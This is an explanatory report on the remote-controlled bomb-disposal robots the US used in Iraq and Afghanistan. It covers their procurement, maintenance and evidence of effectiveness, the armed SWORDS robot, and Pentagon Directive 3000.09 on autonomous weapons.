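# Counter-IED Robots in Iraq and Afghanistan as a Precedent for Military Autonomy

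## How soldiers used remote-controlled robots against roadside bombs

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US forces sent thousands of small remote-controlled robots to inspect and destroy improvised explosive devices (IEDs), the homemade bombs that insurgents often hid beside or under roads. The two main models were PackBot, made by iRobot, and TALON, made by the engineering firm Foster-Miller, both Massachusetts companies. These robots are unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs). American troops had little earlier experience of ground robots in combat, which makes the episode an obvious precedent for how armies will adopt machines that need less human direction. How good a precedent it is depends on how soldiers and robots divided the work, and soldiers made nearly all the decisions.

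### Bombs and bomb disposal

An IED needs an explosive charge, which can be as simple as an artillery shell, and a trigger. Insurgents used trip wires, pressure-sensitive bars, infrared beams and radio signals as triggers, and sometimes wired several bombs in a chain to catch a whole convoy, according to *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter's (2013) doctoral study of bomb-disposal troops. According to *U.S. bomb blasters busy all over Iraq*, an Associated Press report by Hanley (2006), the US command in Baghdad counted 5,607 roadside-bomb attacks in 2004 and 10,593 in 2005, and the bombs' share of American military deaths in Iraq rose from 23 to 48 per cent over those two years.

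Specialists in explosive ordnance disposal (EOD), the military trade of identifying bombs and making them safe, cleared the bombs, usually in teams of two or three. Ordinary soldiers who spotted something suspicious stopped, called for a team and waited. Hanley heard of one wait that lasted 24 hours. Without a robot, a technician put on a hot, heavy armoured suit, walked up to the device and worked on it by hand. According to Brookings' *Robots at War*, a person may have to stand 50 yards (46 m) from a bomb to escape death, and half a mile (800 m) away to escape injury from fragments.

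The British Army had faced the same problem in Northern Ireland, and its remote-controlled Wheelbarrow of 1972 was the forerunner of the later machines. American teams had a few robots by the late 1990s. Master Sergeant Ted Bogosh, a marine who managed the military's robot repair facility, recalled their limits in *Robots Take the Heat*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA. Most had no claw, so they could only look at a bomb or drop a charge beside it, and some ran out of power before the job was over. Bogosh also said that insurgents watched how far from a bomb the Americans stopped, then began planting a second bomb at that distance.

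### PackBot and TALON

Robots vary widely in how much a person controls them, and the small ones that troops took to roadside bombs were at the remote-control end of the range. In the simplest case, a person watches the vehicle and steers it. In teleoperation, the person steers using the vehicle's own cameras, over a radio or cable link, and doesn't need to see the vehicle. A more capable vehicle can drive itself between points that a person has chosen on a map. Autonomy is the degree to which a machine senses, plans and decides for itself within a given task, and at the most autonomous end of the range a person supplies only the task. Crusher, an experimental six-ton vehicle for the US Army, could run in any of these modes, according to the Department of Defense's *FY 2009-2034 Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* (2009).

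PackBot was the field version of Urbie, a prototype that iRobot built with two universities and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, paid for Urbie through a programme on mobile robots. PackBot's first wartime deployment was in Afghanistan in July 2002, after General Jack Keane, the Army's vice chief of staff, saw pictures of soldiers clearing caves with grappling hooks and asked why they were not using robots. It runs on two tracks and has two "flippers", short tracked arms that rotate 360 degrees and lever the body over kerbs and up stairs. The bomb-disposal model weighed under 53 lb (24 kg) and had an arm that reached 2 m, with a zoom camera at the end.

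TALON was bigger, at 115 lb (52 kg) or more, and also ran on tracks, with several cameras and a gripper. Its users valued its speed of 5 mph (8 km/h) and its quick startup. Magnuson reports in *Fearless warriors* that Army Staff Sergeant Robert Shallbetter, one of five EOD specialists who gave the manufacturers their opinions at a conference, said TALON was ready as soon as his unit arrived, while PackBot took 90 to 120 seconds. The delay mattered because the crew spent it parked near a bomb.

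In 2009, the Department of Defense listed the same control range for the military versions of PackBot and TALON, 656 ft (200 m) by fibre-optic cable and 2,624 ft (800 m) by radio. On a realistic mission, PackBot ran for 2 hours and TALON for 4. One soldier could carry a bare PackBot, but the robot, its controls and batteries for two missions weighed 135 lb (61 kg) together. The equivalent TALON set weighed 165 lb (75 kg). Both robots had a firing circuit, an electrical connection to the explosive tools used in EOD, so an operator could place a charge with the arm and set it off from a distance.

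The operator drove the robot from an operator control unit, a screen with hand controls. In 2005 the unit was about the size of a laptop and was carried in a briefcase. It showed camera video and the state of the robot's mechanisms, and the operator steered with a joystick, a knob or a panel. By 2012 some soldiers in Afghanistan were driving PackBots with an ordinary video game controller plugged into a toughened laptop. *Robots to help TF Muleskinner Soldiers counter IED threat* (Thatcher, 2012) describes the course for convoy troops there, which consisted of at least 20 hours of practice over four or five days, by day and by night, followed by a five-hour test. These soldiers were not EOD technicians, and they used the robot to look at objects that seemed odd but did not justify calling an EOD team.

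### A call near Balad

Hanley followed one call from start to finish in the spring of 2006. A patrol had found a 155 mm artillery shell beside a road two miles from Balad Air Base, north of Baghdad. Air Force Technical Sergeant Jake Smith and Senior Airman Kyle Churchill, 23, responded with a TALON robot.

| Stage | What the robot did | What people did and decided |
|---|---|---|
| Sighting | Nothing | The patrol spotted the shell and called for EOD |
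| Approach | Rolled up to the shell, trailing a fibre-optic cable | Churchill steered from an armoured Humvee about 100 yards (90 m) away |
| Inspection | Sent back close-up video | Churchill chose the angles and studied the device |
| Disarming | Pulled the detonator away from the explosive with its gripper | Churchill directed the arm throughout |
| Return | Carried the detonator back up the road and put it down | Smith lay on his stomach to check it for a blasting cap, then bagged it as evidence |
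| Disposal | Nothing | Smith moved the shell further from the road, attached plastic explosive, shouted a warning and set it off |

The shell blew up at 12:32 p.m., two hours after the first call. The team's own work took about 65 minutes of that. The TALON made no choices at any stage. Smith still handled both the detonator and the shell, but the robot did the most dangerous part, separating them, which Smith said he would otherwise have done by hand in the armoured suit.

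Disarming a bomb so delicately was unusual. Sergeant First Class Gregory Carroll, who led an EOD robotics team in Baghdad, said in New Atlas' *Talon Explosive Ordnance Disposal robot gainfully employed in Baghdad* (2005) that 95 per cent of the robots' use was for reconnaissance and delivering explosives. According to IEEE Spectrum (2008), teams tried to recover an unusual device intact, because a laboratory near Baghdad airport could often work out who had built it. If the device was a familiar type, or looked hard to disable, they had the robot put plastic explosive on it and blew it up where it lay. Teams made this choice using knowledge the robot didn't have, of what other bombs in the area looked like and what the laboratory's staff wanted.

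Remote control also led to mistakes. Days before the Balad call, Churchill had driven another TALON over a pressure plate beside two shells, and the explosion wrecked the robot. Carpenter reviews earlier robotics research which found that operators who rely on video often misjudge a robot's position and stability.

Working from farther away took more time. At 5 mph, a TALON needs about 40 seconds to cover the 100 yards at Balad, but six minutes to cover the 800 m of its full radio range. At a more careful 6.5 km/h, driving 800 m to look at a bomb and returning takes nearly fifteen minutes, about an eighth of a PackBot's two-hour endurance. If the robot then has to go back with a charge, the driving time doubles. Carroll considered "time on target" the greatest danger, because the longer a team stayed, the more time insurgents had to attack it. EOD specialists told Magnuson's conference that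 they found rocks and lumps of concrete that insurgents had placed around bombs to slow the robots down.

### Jammers and the control link

Many bombers set off their devices by radio, so American troops used jammers, transmitters that drown out the trigger signal. *The Secret History of Iraq's Invisible War* (Shachtman, 2011) reports that the Pentagon bought more than 50,000 jammers for over $17 billion, and that they eventually denied insurgents the use of remote-controlled bombs. But robots also receive commands and send video by radio, and jammers and other nearby transmitters could interfere with their controls. In AFCEA's *U.S. Robots Surge Onto the Battlefield*, Duane Gotvald, deputy manager of the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office, which supplied and repaired ground robots for the Army and Marine Corps, named the crowded airwaves as a major difficulty.

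A team in that position might lose the robot if it kept the jammer on, but if it turned the jammer off, someone watching from a rooftop might set off the bomb by telephone. A more powerful control radio would not easily solve the problem, because radios could also interfere with the jammers. Route Fifty's *Counter-IED systems jam tactical comms in Iraq* reports that the Naval Sea Systems Command, which managed the jammers, told industry that the jammers could silence nearby military radios completely and that active radios could make the jammers ineffective. The Navy was writing about battlefield radios in general, so Gotvald's remarks are more direct evidence about robots.

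The fibre-optic cable solved the jamming problem because it carries light, which radio jammers can't disrupt. But it limited the robot's range to 200 m, compared with 800 m by radio. Fragments from a large bomb can travel half a mile, or about 800 m, so a crew at 200 m was well within their reach and had to rely on its vehicle's armour. The cable could also snag on broken concrete.

### What the robots did by themselves

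Joseph Dyer, a retired vice admiral and iRobot's chief operating officer, said in a 2010 interview for Scientific American's *Are Military Bots the Best Way to Clear Improvised Explosive Devices?* that a robot that lost its signal stayed where it was. Somebody then had to go out and fetch it, "which is not a popular thing". Dyer described two planned functions, one that would drive the robot back to the last place where it had a signal and another that would hold a heading, like cruise control in a car. Neither was ready yet, eight years after the first PackBots reached Afghanistan, and each robot still needed its own operator with a joystick. Dyer's account of these limits is easy to believe because he had robots to sell and therefore reason to exaggerate their independence.

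Fielded PackBots could right themselves after rolling over. According to NASA, their flippers put them back on their tracks within seconds. *How many robots does it take?* (Aylward, 2018), an Army magazine article, likewise describes the PackBot flipping over and rolling on. Neither source makes clear whether the operator had to command the movement. Either way, the movement was mechanical and involved no judgement about a bomb.

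Research robots could do more on their own than the robots soldiers used against roadside bombs. Urbie, PackBot's prototype, climbed several flights of stairs with no one at the controls, using its sensors and vision software to find the steps and stay in the middle of them. The PackBots that soldiers received could also climb stairs, but NASA attributes the self-steering to the prototype. The two Crusher vehicles, which had a fully autonomous mode, covered over 1,400 km in trials. By 2009 the Army also had 30 robots in service that patrolled semi-autonomously around valuable stores, a far more predictable task than approaching a bomb whose maker has watched the previous team work.

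In 2005, when AFCEA's interviewer asked Bogosh how autonomous the robots were, he said that some could perform some actions autonomously but all of them required an operator. He declined to say more because insurgents read such articles, so the wartime public record may be incomplete. Dyer's description five years later suggests that little was left out, at least about iRobot's machines.

### How operators felt about their robots

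The press had reported that soldiers grew fond of their robots, and Carpenter set out to learn whether the reports were true. She gave 23 EOD personnel a questionnaire about their backgrounds and interviewed each of them alone, using prepared questions with room for follow-ups. They came from every branch of the military, according to Nature World News (2013). Her interviewees were volunteers, recruited partly through social networks and military contacts, and the group was too small to show how common any feeling was.

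The soldiers regarded the robots as tools rather than colleagues, and rarely mentioned what they expected of a human teammate when talking about them. Yet they often gave the robots human or animal traits. Carpenter reports in her later book that, when asked why, they mentioned humour, boredom, loneliness, the operator's age and the time spent with a particular robot. Some felt anger or sadness when a robot blew up. The Army encouraged this way of talking about robots. In a 2010 recruitment video, a sergeant introduced a TALON as the fourth member of his three-man team.

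Her study provides less evidence about trust. She cites reports collected by another researcher, Roderick, that operators trusted the robots enough to send them in place of people, but these reports are background to her study rather than part of its results.

In PBS's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield*, she argued that operators who feel attached to a robot will decide differently about using it, and she worried that they would hesitate. The interviewees denied that emotion had ever affected their performance, but people are poor judges of this and an interview cannot measure it, so her worry remains a reasonable guess. The teams' known behaviour points the other way. Brookings relates that a Navy chief petty officer who had lost a PackBot to a bomb wrote of it almost as a fallen comrade, but added that "when a robot dies, you don't have to write a letter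 to its mother". Operators kept sending robots out whatever they felt about them, and damaged ones reached Bogosh's repair crews every day, some in pieces.

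## How the US military bought, fielded and repaired thousands of robots

Teams could risk losing robots because the military kept buying more. The Robotic Systems Joint Project Office dates from 1989, and before 2004 it looked after a small number of machines that dealt with bombs and land mines in Bosnia and Kosovo. Gotvald told AFCEA that the Pentagon asked the office for 162 robots for Iraq and Afghanistan in 2004 and at first kept the request secret. By 2005 the office had fielded 1,800, as units began to use robots for reconnaissance as well as bomb disposal. By about 2008 the region had more than 5,000 robots of roughly 20 types, and they outnumbered American armoured fighting vehicles there.

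The Department of Defense's April 2009 roadmap puts the number of robots bought and sent to the wars at more than 6,000. *Gaining Ground*, a trade-magazine article (Tuttle 2017), gives a later figure of about 7,000 robots and more than 125,000 missions. These numbers don't all count the same thing. The 2004 figure is a request, the 2008 figure counts robots in the region at one time, and the 2009 figure counts all robots bought since the wars began, presumably including those that bombs had already destroyed.

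### Two ways to buy a robot

An urgent purchase started when troops in combat reported that they needed something they did not have. The Pentagon then looked for an existing robot that it could buy or upgrade. If no machine could do the job, it paid for research. War funds covered the purchase, and the project office trained the users and repaired the robots. These robots had no permanent budget line, so their support would end when the war funding did.

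The MARCbot, a 25 lb (11 kg) wheeled robot with a camera on a movable arm, reached troops this way. It had no gripper, and patrols used it only to look at suspicious objects. The government bought the engineering drawings from the manufacturer, Exponent, so that a second company could build it. The military had fielded 670 by April 2009. The Robotic Systems Joint Project Office's *Unmanned Ground Systems Roadmap Addendum* (2012) lists 850 of one version and 496 of a newer one.

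Some purchases happened quickly. In 2005 John Parmentola, who oversaw the Army's research laboratories, wanted to put Fido, a sensor that detects traces of explosives, on a robot. He told Aylward that his team wrote its selection criteria on a single sheet of paper and gave three companies half an hour each to present. The team heard the presentations and chose PackBot by vote in two hours. Ninety days after the money arrived, it had a tested prototype and training manuals. It shipped four robots to Iraq, and after generally good reports from soldiers, the Pentagon's counter-IED agency ordered 120. Parmentola had the idea before he knew of any request for it. He then looked for a statement of need and found one for a machine that could inspect the underside of a vehicle.

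In a program of record, a military school first writes down what the robot must do. Officials then approve a program, companies build and test prototypes, and a further decision allows production. An urgent request could field robots faster. By July 2012, 64 M160s, remote-controlled vehicles that beat the ground with a flail to set off mines, were already in Afghanistan under an urgent request. The M160's program of record had won production approval in May 2011, but the project office did not expect it to equip a first unit until late 2015.

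PackBot and TALON had their own program of record, the Man Transportable Robotic System, which supplied EOD teams in all four services. It was approved for production in 2005 and had fielded 1,439 robots by April 2009, towards a target of 2,338. SpaceDaily's *Foster-Miller Awarded $96 Million Contract For Additional TALON Robots* (2005) reports that the TALON order grew from $27.5 million for 250 robots to $124 million for up to 1,200, or roughly $100,000 each.

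The military could buy the same robot model through the program of record or through an urgent request. The project office kept a separate stock of PackBots and TALONs under urgent requests, partly for engineers who cleared roads. Lieutenant Colonel David Jarvis, a Marine engineer officer, told Defense Media Network that all the robots "we have been using" came from urgent needs statements. He was probably referring to the engineers' robots, since Marine EOD teams used robots from the program of record.

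### The xBot contract

In 2007 the Army set out to buy up to 3,000 small robots over five years, along with spare parts, training and repairs. The contract, known as xBot, would extend the use of robots from EOD specialists to the general infantry. According to iRobot's *Company Selected to Deliver up to 3,000 Military Robots* (2007), the winner would be the cheapest bidder that met the technical requirements and seemed able to deliver.

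On 14 September the Army chose Robotic FX, a small Illinois firm that had bid $279.9 million with a robot called the Negotiator. The firm's founder, Jameel Ahed, used to work for iRobot, which had already sued, alleging that the Negotiator was a copy of its PackBot. Buderi writes in *IRobot Wins $286 Million Army Contract* that the lawsuits revealed Ahed had destroyed some of the evidence.

The US Attorney's office argued alongside Robotic FX that an injunction would delay robots on their way to troops. But in October the Army's contracting officer, Joanne Byrd, set the award aside. In a letter quoted in Xconomy's *Army Is Prepared to Award “XBot” Contract to IRobot*, she called iRobot's protests "not clearly meritorious" but said they raised questions about the award. She ordered a new assessment of whether Robotic FX could be trusted to perform the contract. In December the Army gave the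 work to iRobot for $286 million, about 2 per cent more than Robotic FX's price. Robotic FX closed under a settlement and handed iRobot some of its assets, including the plans for the Negotiator.

Both robots had met the Army's technical requirements, so price and then one bidder's conduct decided the contest. The result did little to show which robot would serve soldiers better. Dyer, who ran iRobot's military business, said in Xconomy's *In Coda to Robotic FX Lawsuit* (2008) that the Negotiator was too small and basic for combat and was not waterproof, so units couldn't hose it down as they did their PackBots. He was criticising a beaten rival's robot, and his own company was about to sell a version of it. The article also repeats a suggestion by Shachtman, then writing for Wired, that Army officials had adjusted the requirements in advance to suit the Negotiator, which they considered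 cheaper and easier to use.

The dispute took three months, which was short for military procurement but long for an urgent request. The first 101 xBots then went out quickly, in early 2008. The design, a lighter PackBot that the Army called the FasTac, also lasted beyond the emergency. By 2012 the project office had picked it for the first stage of a Marine Corps program of record for clearing roads.

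### Repair, training and doctrine

The Army's normal supply system was not set up to handle the repairs that came with buying robots at this rate. The project office ran a main workshop of 30,000 sq ft (2,800 m²) with more than 100 reservists, a centre half that size in Iraq and, later, a site in Afghanistan. When a unit brought in a damaged robot, staff repaired or replaced it within four hours. By 2012 these centres either swapped the whole robot or replaced the broken part and sent that part back to the manufacturer.

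The four-hour figure measures how soon a unit had a working robot again, not how often robots failed. *2,000th TALON Military Robot Deployed* (2008), from Foster-Miller's parent company, QinetiQ North America, states that a TALON could return to service after blast damage more than ten times, on average, before it needed replacing. The company did not say how many TALONs it had lost, or how many had broken down for reasons other than blasts. Tuttle reports that the Pentagon thought the robots needed to be more reliable and better able to survive.

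Training and doctrine came after the equipment. The project office's instructors taught more than 6,000 soldiers and marines to use ground robots, but in 2012, ten years after the first PackBots reached Afghanistan, the Army was still setting up robot training at its home bases. Gotvald said his office mainly taught what a robot could do. The Army's schools were responsible for how units should use robots on missions, and the office had posted staff there to help write the doctrine. By then more than 5,000 robots were in the field. The Robotic Systems Joint Project Office later acknowledged that urgent buying had produced "a parallel management system" that bypassed many normal support procedures, though it considered this understandable in wartime.

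### Evidence on lives saved

Officials and manufacturers often gave mission counts as evidence that the robots worked. The counts are hard to reconcile.

| Date | Who counted | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Foster-Miller | More than 50,000 EOD missions by TALONs, with over 250 in the war zones |
| October 2006 | Department of Defense | Over 11,000 IED situations to which ground robots responded |
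| October 2008 | Department of Defense | Over 30,000 missions by ground robots, which detected or neutralised over 15,000 IEDs |

The 2006 figure comes from the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* (2007). Foster-Miller's total for a single model in 2005 is larger than the Pentagon's total for all ground robots three years later. The company may have counted every outing, including routine inspections, while the Pentagon counted only some of them. Neither count measures how many casualties the robots prevented.

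William Ribich, who headed the QinetiQ division that included Foster-Miller, went further in 2008 and said that TALON had helped save thousands of EOD technicians and engineers from injury or possible death. He gave no breakdown. Even if TALON is credited with all 15,000 IEDs in the Pentagon's figure, saving at least 2,000 people would mean at least one person saved for every seven or eight bombs. Trained technicians in armoured suits are unlikely to have been hurt that often without the robot.

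A wrecked robot doesn't necessarily mean that a life was saved. Parmentola owns a piece of a Fido-equipped PackBot that an IED blew up, and he says the robot saved a soldier's life. It may have, but without a robot the team might have spotted the trigger or destroyed the bomb from a distance. Churchill drove his TALON over a pressure plate that a technician on foot might have stepped on, or might have seen in time.

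Casualty trends can't settle the question either, because the military changed so much else at the same time. Jammers spread, tactics changed, and the Pentagon devoted $22.7 billion to mine-resistant vehicles, about 80 times the maximum value of the xBot contract. The $22.7 billion figure comes from *Warfighter Support* (2010), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress. GAO was auditing the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization, the agency that had ordered Parmentola's robots, and found that the agency had no reliable way to measure what it achieved with the more than $17 billion Congress had given it.

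The agency tracked things like how quickly it answered requests from the field. Its officials told GAO that they could not establish a statistical link between their work and trends in IED attacks, partly because troops in combat had more urgent work than collecting data. Outside analysts once found that attacks had increased in areas where the agency had introduced a measure meant to reduce them. The agency did not study this result, because it would not demonstrate effectiveness. The increase might have had another cause, but the agency could not know which of its purchases worked if it set aside unfavourable results.

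Little had improved by 2016, when the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency's successor had failed to establish whether more than $100 million of equipment worked, according to Military Times' *Effectiveness of some counter-IED efforts unproved, Pentagon report finds* (2016). By then the Army had disbanded the team that gathered such information in the war zones. The two audits explain why nobody can separate the robots' effect from everything else, but they covered counter-IED equipment in general and are not evidence that robots failed.

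Judging by what happened at individual bombs, the robots very likely saved lives, but any particular number is a guess. At Balad, for instance, the robot took Smith's place for the most dangerous step. Repeated over thousands of bombs, that must have prevented some deaths, even if the risk each time was small. The MARCbot also let patrols look closely at suspicious objects. If an object was rubbish, the patrol could drive on instead of calling an EOD team and waiting by the road, where it was an easy target. The Department of Defense's 2009 roadmap credits the MARCbot with reducing these false alarms but gives no figure.

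### The fleet after the wars

When American troops left Iraq at the end of 2011, the Army had thousands of robots and no permanent funding to maintain many of them. In March 2012 Lieutenant General John Campbell, a deputy chief of staff, approved keeping selected models until programs of record could replace them. The selection drew on an analysis of what each type would cost to buy, refurbish, store and maintain. The models kept included later versions of the PackBot and TALON. The MARCbot was not listed, and its support was due to end with the overseas operations. iRobot no longer made the chassis of the oldest PackBots, so the project office planned to rebuild those robots on the newer chassis.

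The remaining robots were still of many different types, so a soldier who had learned to use one might move to a unit with another and have to retrain. Bryan McVeigh, the Army's project manager, defended the wartime purchases as right for the mission, but said that the robots often had only one capability and ran on expensive proprietary software. To address these problems, the project office first published a set of common rules in December 2011 for how a robot's parts connect and communicate. The government owns the rules, so any company can build an arm, a radio or a controller that fits.

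By January 2018 the Army planned to replace much of the collection with three models that followed these rules. The smallest would weigh at most 25 lb (11 kg), so that a soldier could carry it in a pack. The largest would weigh up to 1,000 lb (450 kg) and do jobs such as disarming car bombs. The medium robot, at 164 lb (74 kg), would replace TALON and was the furthest along in development. Endeavor Robotics, an iRobot spin-off, had won a $100 million contract for it in October 2017.

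This competition also led to a lawsuit, in which the Israeli firm Roboteam accused Endeavor of hiring lobbyists to spread false information about Roboteam's Chinese investors. A federal judge dismissed the case in April 2018 (WBUR, 2018). The Army expected production of the medium robot to begin in the 2019 fiscal year, about 14 years after the four services' joint program for PackBot and TALON won production approval.

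## The armed TALON and the rules on autonomous weapons

The Army also put a machine gun on TALON and called the armed version SWORDS. The acronym begins with "Special Weapons Observation", but sources give different versions of the rest of the name. Three of these robots went to Iraq in June 2007 and never fired a shot in combat. A person steered SWORDS by remote control, as with the bomb-disposal TALON, but the Army treated the armed version far more warily.

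### Developing SWORDS

Robert Quinn, who managed the TALON business at Foster-Miller, said the idea came from soldiers who were losing comrades and asked for weapons on the robot. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*, Foster-Miller and the Army's Picatinny Arsenal spent six months and about $2 million arming a TALON. Each armed robot, called SWORDS, cost $200,000, about twice as much as an ordinary TALON. From up to half a mile (800 m) away, the operator identified a target on video from the robot's cameras and pressed a button to fire.

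By January 2005 the Army had tested SWORDS for a year, partly to see whether it could withstand radio jammers. It planned to send 18 of the robots to Iraq that spring, but sent none for more than two years. Lemonodor's *SWORDS* (2007), a blog post, attributes the delay to safety concerns. The robots occasionally spun out of control, and a weak signal could delay the operator's commands. Bomb-disposal crews could tolerate these faults, but an armed robot that spun during a firefight might point a loaded gun at its own side. Engineers reworked the robot, and it passed a safety certification in 2006.

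### Why SWORDS stalled in Iraq

In April 2008 Popular Mechanics reported that the Army had pulled SWORDS off the battlefield almost immediately. Its source was Kevin Fahey, the Army's program executive officer for ground combat systems, who was answering a question at a robotics conference. He understood that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move", though it had never fired by mistake. Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded* then corrected the story. Fahey told the blog by email that SWORDS was still deployed, and Cynthia Black, a Foster-Miller spokeswoman, called the story "an urban legend".

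Black acknowledged three cases in which SWORDS had moved without a command, all before the 2006 certification. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint caused another, and the company had since duplicated the wiring and double-soldered the connections. In the other case, testers left a robot running on a 45-degree slope for two and a half hours, until its motor overheated and shut off and the robot slid downhill.

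The robots were in Iraq but were hardly used. Magnuson reported in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* that they stood in fixed positions behind sandbags. Quinn told him that senior Army leaders were uncomfortable with sending them on combat missions, and asked why the Army didn't just put the gun on a tripod. Fahey said that the turret had moved by itself and "everybody lost confidence in it". He blamed the urgent request for SWORDS, which had led to rushed development and less thorough engineering. Rushed development had worked well for the explosive-sniffing PackBot, but a fault in that robot was likely to result only in its own loss.

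Almost a decade after the deployment, Magnuson gave a different version in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*. The chassis, not the turret, had moved at a demonstration for senior officers shortly before the robots left for Iraq. The battlefield commander in Iraq then ordered that they be used only as stationary guns.

Fahey oversaw the program and could speak authoritatively about its status, but he didn't claim to have seen the gun move. Black's company knew the robot's faults better than anyone, but it also had a product to defend. Quinn worked for the same company, so his admission that the robots were stuck behind sandbags carries more weight than Black's denial. *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), a paper for the Naval War College, quotes Duane Gotvald of the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office, whose account largely fits Quinn's. Gotvald said that the 3rd Infantry Division had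 used the robots for surveillance and guard duty but had not used the gun in combat, that SWORDS had no funding, and that "some technical issues still remain".

The facts of the deployment are therefore fairly clear, but it is uncertain what went wrong with the robots. If Magnuson's later version is right, a robot may have moved without a command after the certification, which Black's account rules out. Gotvald's remark suggests that repairs by Black's company had not solved everything, but he didn't name the remaining problems. In a follow-up quoted in Slashdot's *The Inside Story of the Armed Robot Pullout Rumor* (2008), Popular Mechanics called them a mystery and asked why SWORDS had lost its funding. Fahey's remarks don't support The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades*, a joking retelling in which the robots tried to aim at American troops.

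The Army authorised 80 more SWORDS but never requested funding for them, and none were built. Fahey feared that one serious accident could keep armed robots out of service for 10 to 20 years. Foster-Miller's parent company developed a successor, MAARS, and demonstrated it in a mock village in 2010. When Magnuson wrote his later column, neither the Army nor the Marine Corps had a program of record for an armed ground robot.

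### The case for and against arming robots

Shay, an Army lieutenant colonel, thought halting SWORDS was wise, whatever the reason for it. She argued that commanders should not use armed ground robots in Iraq or Afghanistan, even if a person decided on every shot.

Shay's legal argument was about telling insurgents from civilians. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians, but insurgents in these wars wore no uniforms and lived among the population. A soldier on the spot can use all his senses to judge who is a threat. A robot's operator usually has only a microphone and a camera, which gives a narrower and less detailed view than the human eye. Walls weaken the control signal, so the operator also has to be close enough to be in danger, and must watch his surroundings as well as the screen. Shay concluded that the operator would be more likely than a soldier on the spot to shoot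 the wrong person.

Supporters said that SWORDS made soldiers more accurate. Quinn claimed that someone who could hit a basketball from 300 m could hit a nickel with the robot, because the gun sat on a stable platform and fired electronically. But accuracy doesn't address Shay's worry, which was about whom the operator would choose to shoot. A better reply to Shay would be that an operator behind cover can safely wait before firing, while a soldier in a doorway often can't. Shay doesn't consider this, and the Iraq deployment produced no evidence either way.

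She also argued that armed robots would undermine counterinsurgency, which depends on winning the population's trust. Driving a robot into someone's home and opening fire would suggest that Americans preferred to endanger the residents rather than themselves. In her view, soldiers have a right to inflict harm partly because they accept the risk of suffering it. She cited a 2006 military survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq, in which only about 40 per cent agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. She feared that killing at a distance would make abuse easier for those who did not agree. This is plausible, but the survey results she cites concern the treatment of civilians, not the effect of robots.

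The main argument for SWORDS was that it would save soldiers' lives. It could go round a corner or into a building before them, when gunshots were the second most common cause of battlefield casualties after improvised bombs. Supporters also compared it to the armed Predator drone and expected robots to cost less than soldiers. Shay replied that a Predator can reach remote places where there are no ground troops, whereas a ground robot's operator is already near the target and carries his own weapon. Each robot also needed its own operator and people to repair it, so it would not reduce the number of soldiers.

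She answered the argument about saving lives by saying that Iraqi and Afghan civilians' lives mattered at least as much as soldiers'. This answer works only if armed robots would kill more civilians. If operators made no more mistakes than soldiers on foot, the case for SWORDS would be much stronger, although her concern about public trust would remain.

### New uses for the same remote control

None of these objections depends on autonomy. Shay limited her argument to teleoperated robots because she thought machines that could apply the laws of war themselves were years or decades away, if possible at all.

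Users can also turn existing robots into weapons. P. W. Singer, a scholar of military technology, reported in his 2009 book *Wired for War* that an American unit in Iraq had improvised armed robots from MARCbots, the small camera robots used by patrols. In July 2016, after a gunman shot dead five police officers in Dallas, police sent a bomb-disposal robot towards him with an explosive charge and detonated it, killing him. People still steered these robots and decided when to kill, so a rule that covered only autonomous weapons would not have applied to either case.

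### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon had no directive on autonomous weapons when SWORDS went to Iraq. It issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. One official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to the Department of Defense. The directive sets conditions for developing and using autonomous weapons but does not ban them.

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets on its own after someone has switched it on. This includes weapons that a supervisor can stop, as long as they can attack without waiting for approval. A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, so a homing missile can be semi-autonomous even if it steers itself to the target.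 The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that these categories depend on the operator's role in choosing targets, not on how sophisticated the weapon is.

Designers of both kinds of weapon must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. A person doesn't have to approve each shot. A US government paper from 2018 defended "appropriate" as a flexible term, since the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. This argument has some merit, because a gun that shoots down incoming rockets may have to fire faster than a person can approve. But the phrase sets no minimum, so it is hard to say what would violate it. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised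 the revision for keeping this ambiguity.

The testing rules are more concrete. Developers must show that hardware and software work as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its operator intended, it must stop or ask for further input. Operators must have clear feedback on what the system is doing and a clear way to switch functions off. The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, poor communications and human error, all of which had caused problems for the wartime robots.

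These tests apply however the military buys the weapon, even if it buys it urgently. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review, but not the testing rules, when there is an urgent military need. Fahey's explanation of what went wrong with SWORDS is a good argument for keeping the testing rules separate from the review.

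The directive excludes unarmed platforms, whether remotely controlled or autonomous. Whether it covers SWORDS is less clear. Its statement of purpose mentions armed, remotely operated platforms, but its rules apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, and SWORDS had no known function for finding or tracking targets. SWORDS was semi-autonomous on a broad reading, because it engaged only targets that its operator selected. On a narrow reading, it was an ordinary gun on a remote-controlled vehicle and fell outside the rules.

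| Machine | Who selects the target | Status under the 2023 text | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| PackBot inspecting a bomb by remote control | Nobody; it is unarmed | Excluded | No |
| A PackBot that drove itself to the bomb | Nobody; it is unarmed | Excluded | No |
| SWORDS | The operator, who also fires | Semi-autonomous on a broad reading, outside the rules on a narrow one | No |
| A SWORDS that selected people and fired on them by itself | The weapon | Autonomous | Yes, twice, unless waived |

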